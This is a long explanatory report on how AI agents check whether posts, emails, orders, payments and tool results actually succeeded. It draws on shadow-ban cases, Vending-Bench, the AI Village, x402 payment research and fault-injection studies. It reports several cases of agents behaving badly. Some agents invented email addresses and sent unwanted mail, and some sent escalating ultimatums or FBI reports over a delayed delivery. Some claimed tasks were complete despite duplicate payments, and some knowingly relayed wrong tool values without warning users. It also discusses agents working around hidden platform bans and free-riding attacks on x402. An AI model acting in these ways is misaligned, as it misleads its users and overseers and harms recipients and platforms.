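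Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such checks by 52,539 users in the decade after the forum opened in 2011. Only 3.4% came from accounts that really had a ban, though some people may have posted out of curiosity rather than suspicion. When Suchow and colleagues asked 500 users in 2021 what had made them suspicious, the most common sign, at 16%, was less engagement than expected. Only 2.7% mentioned that a friend couldn't find their profile or that it didn't appear in a private browser window. Some had mistaken technical glitches for a ban. Agents can make the same mistake, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the last of the nine cases.

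### Whether agents should look for bans

Reddit's shadow ban was meant to make spam bots useless, according to TNW (2015). Everything looked normal to the bot, so the people running it had no reason to try more complex methods. A spammer who learns of a ban can open a new account the same day. If every agent checked whether its posts were visible and adjusted its behaviour until they were, hidden bans would stop working against the accounts they were designed for.

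Hiding posts without telling their authors harms people who meant no harm. Hacker News acknowledged in its announcement that filters have false positives and that banned accounts sometimes post good comments. It let established users vouch for a dead post, but this helps only if one of them has turned on the setting that shows dead posts and sees it. The site doesn't notify authors when a post dies, according to kgolubic-com.pages.dev's *why are there so many dead posts on hacker news*. Users can appeal a ban by email, but they have to discover it first.

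In the discussion *Should HN be more transparent about shadow bans?*, tonymet, who has run such systems for social media, accepts that openness lets people game the rules but doesn't want to keep asking the moderators whether he has a ban. Others reply that having to write a personal email is useful friction because casual spammers won't bother.

When a platform hides posts secretly, the poster also loses the chance to learn from a notice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which hiding offensive content had no effect on users' behaviour. It also cites an earlier Facebook study, in which removing comments and notifying the people who wrote them made similar comments less likely, while filtering comments had no significant effect. Similarly, a well-meaning agent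 can't correct a mistake if nobody tells it about the mistake.

The case is less clear for a declared bot than Tenner suggests. Tenner complains that sites treat an AI that announces itself no better than one that hides, and that this rewards concealment. But the Hacker News moderator dang has written that the site doesn't allow AI-generated text at all, although it has no such rule yet for linked articles. The email doesn't say what Tenner posted, but if it was posting its own text, then by saying it was an AI it was admitting that it broke the rules, and the hidden ban may have been correct.

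Looking at a public page while logged out is harmless, and keeping a ban secret does little against anyone who knows this trick, which people have described in blog posts for years. The agent's next step matters more. If it treats the ban as an obstacle to its goal, it does what the platform feared. It can instead stop posting, tell its operator what it observed, and leave it to the operator to write to the moderators. This does the platform no harm and saves it some unwanted posts.

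Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* defines shadow bans as sanctions that those affected can't detect, and examines them under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 17 of the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove content, demote it or reduce its visibility. The platform must send the statement by the day the restriction begins, if it has the user's contact details. No statement is required for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception that doesn't depend on whether a machine posted it.

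Tenner reports that its post on lemmy.world, a community forum, also disappeared. In this one case, it didn't need a probe or a calculation to find out why, because the moderation log showed that the post was removed for coming from an account less than seven days old.

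## Emails, orders and payments that are accepted but never completed

An email, stock order or payment may take hours or days to complete after being accepted, and until then an agent can't easily tell a slow success from a failure. A forum post is easier to check, because a logged-out visitor can see within seconds whether it is public.

### What a mail server promises

An email usually passes through at least two servers. The agent's own provider accepts the message, queues it and contacts the recipient's server, which replies with a three-digit code. A code that starts with 2 means the server accepts the message, 4 means "try again later", and 5 means a permanent refusal. A server that accepts a message is responsible for delivering it or reporting that it couldn't, but acceptance doesn't guarantee that the message will reach the inbox.

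When the recipient's server refuses a message, or the sending server runs out of retries, the sender gets a report called a bounce. *Why are my emails bouncing?*, by AgentMail, a company that provides mailboxes for AI agents, separates permanent bounces (for example, the address doesn't exist) from transient ones (for example, the mailbox is full). A bounce can arrive long after the agent has started other work. Nielsen (2025), a programme coordinator at the City University of New York, sent a help desk a copy of a bounce that read "exceeded max retries without delivery".

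The call that sends an email doesn't return bounces, so the agent has to look for them. Nylas' *Agent Account Bounce Monitoring* describes an email service in which an immediate send triggers no delivery notice and bounces arrive as separate events.

Spam filtering is harder to detect because filters usually don't notify the sender. A filter can move an accepted message to the spam folder or discard it, based partly on the reputation of the sending server and domain, which an agent may share with strangers. The $200/Month CEO, a newsletter about AI-run ventures, blames a shared email domain for the failure of one called Grove, which got only one real reply, though people may also have ignored sales emails that reached them. Other senders do pose a risk. AgentMail's *Outbound email disruption on August 19, 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services stopped outgoing mail for all AgentMail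 customers for about eight hours because a few accounts had sent spam.

### Three hundred emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with a computer and an email account, pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks in 2025, the Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

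AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* describes agents that used bounce messages to judge whether their emails had been delivered. Six of 29 emails to technology and gaming addresses bounced, but none of 60 to healthcare organisations did, so the agents recorded "60/60 delivered" and concluded that addresses beginning with "wellness@" were especially reliable. This account is a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may contain errors.

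The absence of a bounce is weak evidence that an email reached its recipient. Some organisations accept mail for any address at their domain and discard what they can't match, and mail sent to a spam folder doesn't bounce either. Sixty deliveries would also exceed the few dozen that Tekofsky counts for the whole two weeks. The web traffic was better evidence. The game had 25 visitors, and the agents traced about half of them to emails, so some messages had evidently arrived, although some of those visits may have come from security software, which also opens links in incoming mail. The most useful check would have been to look for each address on the organisation's own website before sending.

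The agents also misread the delay. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), another AI-written summary, says they emailed more than 50 organisations on 28 October and found no substantive answers the next day, apart from one polite refusal. A few automatic replies promised an answer within five business days, so one day's silence meant almost nothing, but the agents sent urgent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

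By December the agents had a stricter routine, which they called "Law M". *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs how Claude Opus 4.5 used it on Christmas Day, when the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. The agent had tried to email the programmer Rob Pike in three sessions, but each ended before it clicked "Send". In the fourth, it saw the "Message sent" notice, checked that its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and found the email at the top with the right time.

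Checking the Sent folder was a sensible guard against mistaking a draft for a sent email. But the folder looks the same whether the message reaches the recipient's inbox, goes to spam or bounces an hour later. Pike's angry post about the email confirmed that he had received it.

In AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents' goal required confirmation that each act was appreciated, which proof of delivery could not provide. By Christmas Day, the count had reached 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply. The agents took the general lack of replies as a good sign until two recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained.

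Tenner, the self-described AI agent with the hidden Hacker News posts, ran its own mail server. In the first email that Schneier published, it reports that other servers accepted six of its seven messages. The seventh got a code 450 because nobody had registered a name for the server's internet address, which only the address's owner can do. The second email comes from agentatwork.xyz, which also calls itself an autonomous agent and says it is using another provider because its own server's address "can't deliver to most mail providers". It doesn't say how it found out. Other servers may have refused its messages openly, or they may have accepted them and nobody ever saw them. An agent that runs its own mail server could send a test message to its own account at each large provider and check both the inbox and the spam folder.

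The same gap exists when agents message each other's owners. *The Silent Message Problem*, from the agent marketplace dealwork.ai, describes an agent that sent a direct message and received the code 201, meaning "created". The site saved the message in its database but never emailed the recipient about it.

### Orders that have not arrived yet

Unlike most emails, an order has an expected delivery date. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that agents often assumed an order had arrived once that date came.

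Backlund and Petersson's simulation gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The agent emails wholesalers to order stock, and a second program writes the wholesalers' replies. The goods reach the agent's storage some days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive. It then has to instruct a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine. They gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

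| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model beat the human on average, but every model had runs that broke down, usually in the same way. The supplier confirmed the order and gave an arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its sub-agent to restock, but the goods weren't due until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent drew the wrong conclusion from this error. It could have waited for the delivery email or checked the inventory again in the evening.

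In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee was still being charged to its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. It sent ultimatums every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, down to one second, while the products were in storage. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of idle messages, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock.

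Backlund and Petersson doubted that full memory caused sales to stop. Across models, the day sales stopped was only weakly correlated with the day the agent's memory filled up (a correlation of 0.167).

These models are now several generations old, so the collapses are weak evidence of what current agents would do. Current agents still find running a shop difficult, however. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the task to a network of machines supplied from a shared warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents it tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock. But they were compared on profit, and an agent can lose money even if it judges every delivery correctly.

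In Anthropic's Project Vend, a real-world test in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. Each sale looked complete in the conversation. Comparing the goods handed over with the money received would have exposed the mistake on the first day.

### When a payment is final

Card payments go through several stages, and an agent can mistake any of the early ones for the last. At authorisation, the customer's bank approves the payment and holds the amount. At capture, the seller claims it. At settlement, the money reaches the seller. This takes one to three days for cards, according to Avalanche's documentation, which compares it with about a second on Avalanche's own blockchain. A payment can be reversed at any stage. The seller can cancel the hold or give a refund, or the customer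 can dispute the charge weeks later. Tenner, which had 24 hours to earn its money, ruled out Stripe, PayPal and three other services because, by its account, they pay out two days after a transaction.

New protocols let agents pay for web services without an account or a card. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and which had handled about 130 million transactions a year later. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, explain it with an agent that buys weather data for one cent:

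1. The agent asks for the data, and the server replies with the HTTP code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
2. The agent signs a payment authorisation and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
3. The server passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the agent's balance.
4. The facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, which takes time to confirm it.
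5. The server releases the data.

The check in step 3 resembles a card authorisation but is weaker, because it doesn't hold any money. The agent can spend its balance elsewhere before step 4 finishes, so a server that releases the data straight after step 3 may never be paid.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a live service that sells AI-generated text through x402. They authorised up to one cent of spending and sent 50 requests at once. The service answered all 50, with output worth 4.7 cents, but only four payments settled, for about a tenth of a cent. Each request passed the check because none of the others had yet reduced the allowance. In another test, the facilitator refused to settle more than ten payments a second, and the service again answered 50 requests but collected payment for only five.

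Buyers can also lose money if the facilitator stops waiting before the blockchain confirms the payment. The facilitator reports a failure, but the payment may still go through. *x402 Payment Timeouts*, by mkmkkkkk, draws on a bug report in the x402 project and explains that the agent then finds the money gone from its wallet and the transaction on the blockchain, while the server answers 402 again. An agent that believes the second 402 and signs a new authorisation may pay twice. Before signing, it should look up the original transaction on the blockchain, which is public and doesn't depend on the facilitator's report.

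Some services distinguish "pending" from "failed", but the agent has to check the body of the reply to tell which it is. Binance's *Settle Payment* documents a facilitator that returns the HTTP code 200 whatever happens. The "success" field is false for both pending and failed payments, but a pending payment also has a transaction number and either no error or one particular timeout code. The caller should repeat the same request until the payment settles or fails. *Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026), a draft that was due to expire on 1 December 2026, proposes a standard receipt that would record the outcome as settled, pending or reversed.

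A seller's system can also block a legitimate retry if it records a payment too early. insumermodel's *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine* discusses sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol that marked a payment token as used before trying to settle the payment. If settlement failed, no money moved, but the seller's system rejected the buyer's second attempt because the token was already marked as used.

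An agent that works for pay can also check whether the money exists before it starts. Tenner looked at a marketplace where AI agents do tasks for rewards that the site is supposed to hold in escrow, meaning that the client deposits the money in advance. Tenner read the escrow accounts on the blockchain and found that they held about half the total advertised rewards. If that is accurate, the site couldn't have paid every reward from escrow at the time.

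### Why looking before retrying is not enough

When a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request or the reply got lost. Sending more messages can't make both sides certain, because those messages can get lost too. This is known as the Two Generals' Problem.

For a payment, the agent only needs to be able to repeat the request without paying twice. The two sides don't have to become certain together, as the generals do in the Two Generals' Problem.

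An agent that looks up a payment and retries only if it is missing can still pay twice if the first request is delayed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work, and compared the outcome of each run with a complete record of what the services had done. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the action took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent the request, the same models checked too early, found nothing and retried, which duplicated the action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

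Li proves that an agent relying only on observations, however well it checks, cannot guarantee both that the job gets done within a time *T* when the first request has vanished and that the action never happens twice. To meet that deadline, the agent must send a second request within *T*. Now suppose the first request was merely slow, by more than *T* plus the time a payment takes to show up in the records. Until the second request goes out, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the first had vanished, so it sends the second request here too, and the action happens twice.

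Agents that had no way to look things up mostly asked a human operator instead, and so duplicated 13% of such actions, compared with about 30% for agents that could check. Li's operator always knew the truth about a failed request, which real operators don't always know, and Li chose how often requests would be late. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing strategies, but not for estimating how often agents pay twice in practice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

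### One payment, with and without a key

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out the request at most once for each key, and returns the original result if it receives the same key again.

Suppose an agent owes a supplier $400. It sends the payment at 10:00:00, gets no response for 30 seconds and stops waiting. It retries at 10:00:40. The table shows the total the supplier receives.

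| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Check the records, then retry without a key if nothing is there | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| The payment went through, but the reply was lost | $800 | $400 | $400 |
| It is in a queue and will go through at 10:01:30 | $800 | $800 | $400 |

In the last row, the retry with the key reaches the service first, and the service pays $400 and stores the key. When the original request comes out of the queue at 10:01:30 with the same key, the service doesn't pay again. The agent didn't need to find out which row applied.

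Without a key, the agent could wait before retrying. If it knew that no request could stay in the queue for more than two minutes, and that payments appeared in the records within another two, it could check the records after four minutes and safely retry if it found nothing. Services rarely publish such limits. When Li varied the delays between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited up to an hour did each job exactly once in only 84% of runs. When the harness attached keys automatically, the figure was 94%, and the jobs took a small fraction of the time.

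An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the agent sends it with the first request and reuses it unchanged in every retry. Once Li let every service accept keys, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". The first request needs a key even if the agent never retries, because a network sometimes delivers one request twice and reports success, so the agent sees no error.

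The wording of a prompt alone can make a weaker model use the wrong key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a valid key and showed them a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two larger GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right with either wording. The tests covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off.

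It is safer for the harness to create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. The harness should store the key, because a late retry could fall in the next period, and recomputing the key would then produce a different one. Two genuine payments of the same amount in one period could also get the same key, and the second would never go through, unless something in the content, such as an invoice number, tells them apart.

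Some agent payment systems don't require keys. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol called ACP, which requires a key in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in the version for AI tools. Coinbase documents an extension to x402 that adds a key, but sellers have to set it up themselves.

### Deadlines and reconciliation

A key makes a retry safe, but the agent still needs a prompt to retry or investigate. For each confirmation it expects, it can record what should arrive, by when, and what it will do if it doesn't arrive. Based on the charities' automatic replies, that deadline would have been five business days. In Vending-Bench, a check on the morning after the expected date would have found the goods. A missed deadline doesn't prove a failure, but having a deadline keeps the agent from waiting indefinitely or from deciding too early,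 as Haiku did, that it has been robbed.

Reconciliation catches errors that the deadlines miss. The agent, or preferably a separate program, regularly compares the list of intended payments with the bank's or blockchain's record. An intended payment with no entry in the record hasn't gone through. Two entries for one intended payment mean it was made twice, and the agent can request a refund but can't undo the extra payment.

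An entry that matches nothing on the list may have been created by a call that returned an error. In *Follow-up*, a developer who uses the payments company Square describes such a case from June 2026. Square charged the customer's card but returned an error page without a payment number, so the developer's software could not match the charge to the order. If the software had attached its own order number to the request, it could have searched for the charge by that number.

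The payment record doesn't show what the seller delivered. Ling and colleagues got the official x402 facilitator to deliver two responses for one payment in 6% of their test rounds. The blockchain showed nothing unusual because exactly one payment had settled each time. The seller could find the loss only by comparing the payments with its own delivery log.

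## Tool results that look normal but are wrong: fault-injection tests

Many of the payment agents in the previous section had problems because a reply came late or not at all. A reply can also arrive on time and in the right format but contain a wrong number. Researchers study such errors by injecting them into replies.

### A broken calculator

In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with deliberately wrong calculator answers. Each answer had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell up to 47% below what they achieved without a calculator. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that later agents also did worse with a persistently misleading tool than with none.

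A short warning that the tool sometimes gave incorrect answers, with a request to verify its output, helped the models. When they also reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and that of Command-R+, a Cohere model, from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had less room to improve, since they already scored 86% and 93% without the warning.

The models were better at judging whether the calculator's answer was right than at correcting it. They often rejected a wrong answer even when they couldn't produce the right one. But on the judging task, the warning made the smaller models reject many correct answers too. Models caught errors more easily when the wrong answer differed from the right one in more characters and when they could solve the problem unaided. They caught far fewer errors in answers above one million.

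The second test used a simulated household robot. An object detector labels what the robot's camera sees, and another program plans the robot's movements from those labels. If the detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, the planner gets the wrong label and no error message. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to look at the image and accept or reject the labels. They scored between 56 and 69 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong calls. The warning changed their scores by one point at most. It can prompt a model to redo a sum, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to recognise objects.

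In *ToolGate* (2026), wrong tool results overturned correct answers from a newer vision model, Qwen3-VL-30B, in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). However, another model labeled which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its labels disagreed on 35% of the cases.

### Four faults in multi-step tasks

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, published in October 2026 by Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University, tested agents that were busy with longer tasks, rather than models that only had to judge a single answer. The 24 tasks come from an existing benchmark and use simulated systems for trading shares, booking travel, managing files and similar work. A typical task has five user requests.

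Kraishan put a layer of code between the agent and its tools to inject one of four faults. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task. Later calls worked normally, but retrying could not restore a missing tool.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Trials in which it treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout error | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | 91.2% |
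| Renamed parameter | An error about an unknown argument | 91.2% |
| Altered value | A normal-looking result with wrong content | 58.8% |
| None | The correct result | 26.8% |

An altered value could be a number off by 20% to 60%, a list with one item missing, or a field with the wrong content. The first three faults are loud failures, and the fourth is silent.

The six models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. The first model in each pair is a reasoning variant, which writes out a chain of thought before it acts. Each model did every task twice under each of the five conditions, for 1,440 trials. The Claude pair did another 480 with an extra instruction, for a total of 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected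 tool.

A separate language model classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input included the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether there had been a fault.

### Why the no-fault rate matters

Agents noticed all three loud faults about equally often, 91.3% of the time overall, although the faults call for different responses. They noticed altered values far less often, about 33 percentage points below the rate for timeouts. Timeouts are the cleanest comparison because they struck at the same point in a typical task.

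Agents reported a problem for 58.8% of the altered values, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. The 58.8% figure may therefore overstate how often they noticed an alteration, since an agent that reported problems at random in 26.8% of trials would score 26.8% on altered values without noticing any of them.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose agents truly notice a share *d* of the altered values and complain about the rest at the usual rate of 26.8%. Then:

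0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268, so *d* ≈ 0.44

In 100 trials with an altered value, agents would notice the fault in about 44, complain for some other reason in 15 and say nothing in 41. By the same calculation, they would notice 88% of loud faults, so the correction widens the gap between the two kinds of fault.

This assumes that agents complain for other reasons equally often with and without a fault. Some of those complaints may be justified, because the simulated systems produce genuine obstacles, such as an account with too little money. However, Kraishan excluded clean trials in which the examined call itself returned a genuine error, and agents acknowledged 90% of those errors. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 24 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is 45.7% to 71.2% for altered values and 17.8% to 36.5% for no fault.

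### Reasoning variants noticed less

Kraishan compared each reasoning variant with its non-reasoning counterpart on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning variants treated the tool result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The rate of noticing fell by 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Only Qwen's result is reliable. Claude's loses statistical significance in a different analysis, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

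The 10.4 points are also not evidence of better adaptation, because the measure mixes good responses with bad ones. An agent counts as having changed its action if its next call uses a different tool or different arguments. Repeating the call is the obvious remedy for a timeout, but it counts as no change. An agent that fails to notice an altered value and goes on to the next step counts as having changed.

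### Recovery when two clean runs disagree

Kraishan counts an agent as having recovered if it leaves the simulated system in exactly the same state as the same model did on a fault-free run of the task. This avoids blaming the fault when the model couldn't do the task anyway. But language models choose their words partly at random, and two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

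The recovery rate was 60.4% after an altered value, 59.6% after a timeout and 59.2% after a renamed parameter. These faults did little measurable harm, since an undisturbed agent scored 63.3%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

The figure for altered values can miss failures, because the fault changed only what the tool returned, not the simulated system. If a user asks how much fuel the car has and the agent passes on a wrong reading, the final state is still correct even though the user has been misinformed.

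Overall, agents that noticed a fault recovered about as often as agents that didn't (55.6% against 55.7%). This comparison hides any benefit from noticing, because altered values are the hardest fault to notice and among the least harmful to the final state. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed recovered somewhat more often, although part of the difference reflects which models notice more.

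A benchmark that scores only the outcome can't separate detecting a fault from recovering from it. ReliabilityBench (2026), as Kraishan describes it, injects timeouts, rate limits, incomplete responses and renamed parameters in four simulated domains and scores the agent by the final state, so a low score could mean that the agent missed the fault, or that it noticed and couldn't work around it.

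### Could the agents have known?

An agent cannot detect some altered values from the reply alone. If a share trades at $150 and the tool returns $195, an agent that has never seen the price has no reason to doubt it, because its view, in Halpern and Moses's terms, is the same as if the price were $195. Other alterations contradict information the agent already has, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that is shorter than it was a moment ago. The 41% that agents missed includes both kinds, so not all of those misses were due to carelessness.

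An agent could have caught even the hidden faults by repeating the call, because each fault occurred only once and the second reply would have been correct. But repeating every call doubles the number of calls, and it doesn't expose a tool that is consistently wrong.

The judging model is another source of uncertainty. On 92 trials that Kraishan also labelled by hand, the two sets of labels agreed 85.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (here about 55%), was 0.69, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes by the judge would shrink the gap between loud and silent faults, so they can't have created it. A bias towards detecting concern wherever the word "error" appears could have widened the gap, but probably not by 33 points.

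None of the six models was among the strongest when the paper came out, which leaves open whether better models have the same weakness.

### Newer models

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each fault is either loud or silent, and either temporary or permanent. With a silent fault, a tool might return a negative number of items in stock. A retry works after a temporary fault, but after a permanent one the agent has to find another tool, or stop if there isn't one.

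Zhu and colleagues ran the faulty tasks with an ordinary prompt and again with one that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover. Without any faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The table shows the share each model completed when faults were present.

| | Loud, temporary | Loud, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
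| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| with the warning | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| with the warning | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

These success rates after silent faults are far below the 60% recovery that Kraishan measured, mainly because the scoring differs. In ToolMaze, an agent has to retry or switch tools to succeed, so one that misses the fault usually fails the task.

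With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of loud temporary faults and 28% of silent ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, about 21 points, because agents recovered from only 38% of the loud ones. Across temporary and permanent faults, the gap averaged 37 points.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports a silent bug in ToolMaze itself. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the benchmark ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model later treated the others as if they had run. The paper's own tests use a corrected version. The bug may have lowered ToolMaze scores generally, but it doesn't explain why silent faults did more damage than loud ones.

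*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks that required searching a collection of 1,665 tools. In some runs, the benchmark replaced tools the agent needed with broken or misleading ones, but always left at least one way to reach the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks normally and 11.4% when only the longest route remained.

When Liu and colleagues tested each kind of replacement separately, silent failures did the most harm. They also examined how four of the models used a broken tool's output. The agents passed a silently wrong value into a later call in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4), but they never passed on an error message this way.

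In Liu and colleagues' example of a silent failure, the tool returns "tuna" as the status of a refund. If the other wrong values were similarly odd, the agents could have caught many of them from the reply alone. That would partly answer the objection that agents can't be expected to spot a wrong price that looks plausible.

With tools blocked, 80.6% of GPT-5.4's failed runs ended with a statement that it couldn't determine the answer, while 65.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ended with an unsupported value. Both count as failures when accuracy is measured, but the first is much better for the user.

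Individual cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026) fit the same pattern. When a required tool was missing, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all said so or declined to continue. In another case, all three, along with other models, relied too heavily on a checking tool that did not test whether the locations in the data were physically plausible.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given altered inputs, failed tasks it could otherwise do. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. That rate isn't comparable with Kraishan's, because choosing only failed runs leaves out every run in which the agent noticed the problem and completed the task.

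### Doubting a result and using it anyway

An agent may notice that a tool result is wrong without saying so. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools: a web search, a sub-agent that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They checked how often the wrong content appeared in the final answers of 14 models.

| Tool | Wrong content in the final answer | The same, on questions the model got right without the tool |
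|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages for plausible errors. When the search results contained an absurd error, such as "11" in place of the German chancellor's name, models still repeated it about one time in eight.

In a smaller test with 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible wrong search results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still did so 33% to 40% of the time. The problem therefore persists in models that are newer and stronger than most of the 14.

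Relying on a search result over memory isn't always a mistake, however, because facts change after a model's training ends. The altered results also gave the same wrong answer, so further searching might not have exposed the error. But changes since training can't justify a different answer about a fixed historical fact. All 14 models could name Laika from memory as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results.

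The code test is more informative because the models could do most of the calculations themselves. Yang and colleagues read the larger Qwen3 thinking model's reasoning in runs where it reported a wrong result. The reasoning mentioned some conflict in 96.0% of those runs, though that figure includes remarks about rounding and formatting. It mentioned the correct value in 64.2% of the runs, but the model warned the user in only 6.9%. Across all models, 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained wrong content came with a warning.

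The prompt had told the models to use the code tool, so they may have understood the job as reporting its output. When six models received the same wrong numbers as information from the user, they adopted only 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the tool. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that the models gave the tool's output special authority. Kraishan draws a similar conclusion under the heading "Agents watch the channel, not the content".

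These results also suggest that it is too early to conclude from the finding about reasoning variants that reasoning makes agents less alert. In both Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues tested, thinking reduced the use of plausible wrong results from all three tools. When the larger model ran code, the rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. Yet Qwen's reasoning variant had the largest drop in noticing in Kraishan's study. The two results could both hold if reasoning models mention fewer of the faults they notice, since Kraishan counts a fault as noticed only if the agent mentions it. The tasks also differ, since a model can rework a sum while thinking but can't work out a flight price that way.

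### Do stronger models trust tools more?

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with a tool that predicts a scientific paper's subject from its text and citation links. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers matched the tool's about 60% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model's matched 98% of the time. The tool could also provide a score indicating when its prediction was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of queries the larger model called the tool once, for the prediction, and never requested the score.

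This reduced accuracy where the agent had a better option. When most of a paper's neighbours in the network shared its subject, an agent that just looked up the neighbours' subjects was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the tool.

The evidence for a general trend is weak. Agreement with the tool had already reached 97% at 3 billion parameters, all the models are small and old, and two 7-billion-parameter models from other families agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed with the tool less often, but its own answers were worse than the tool's.

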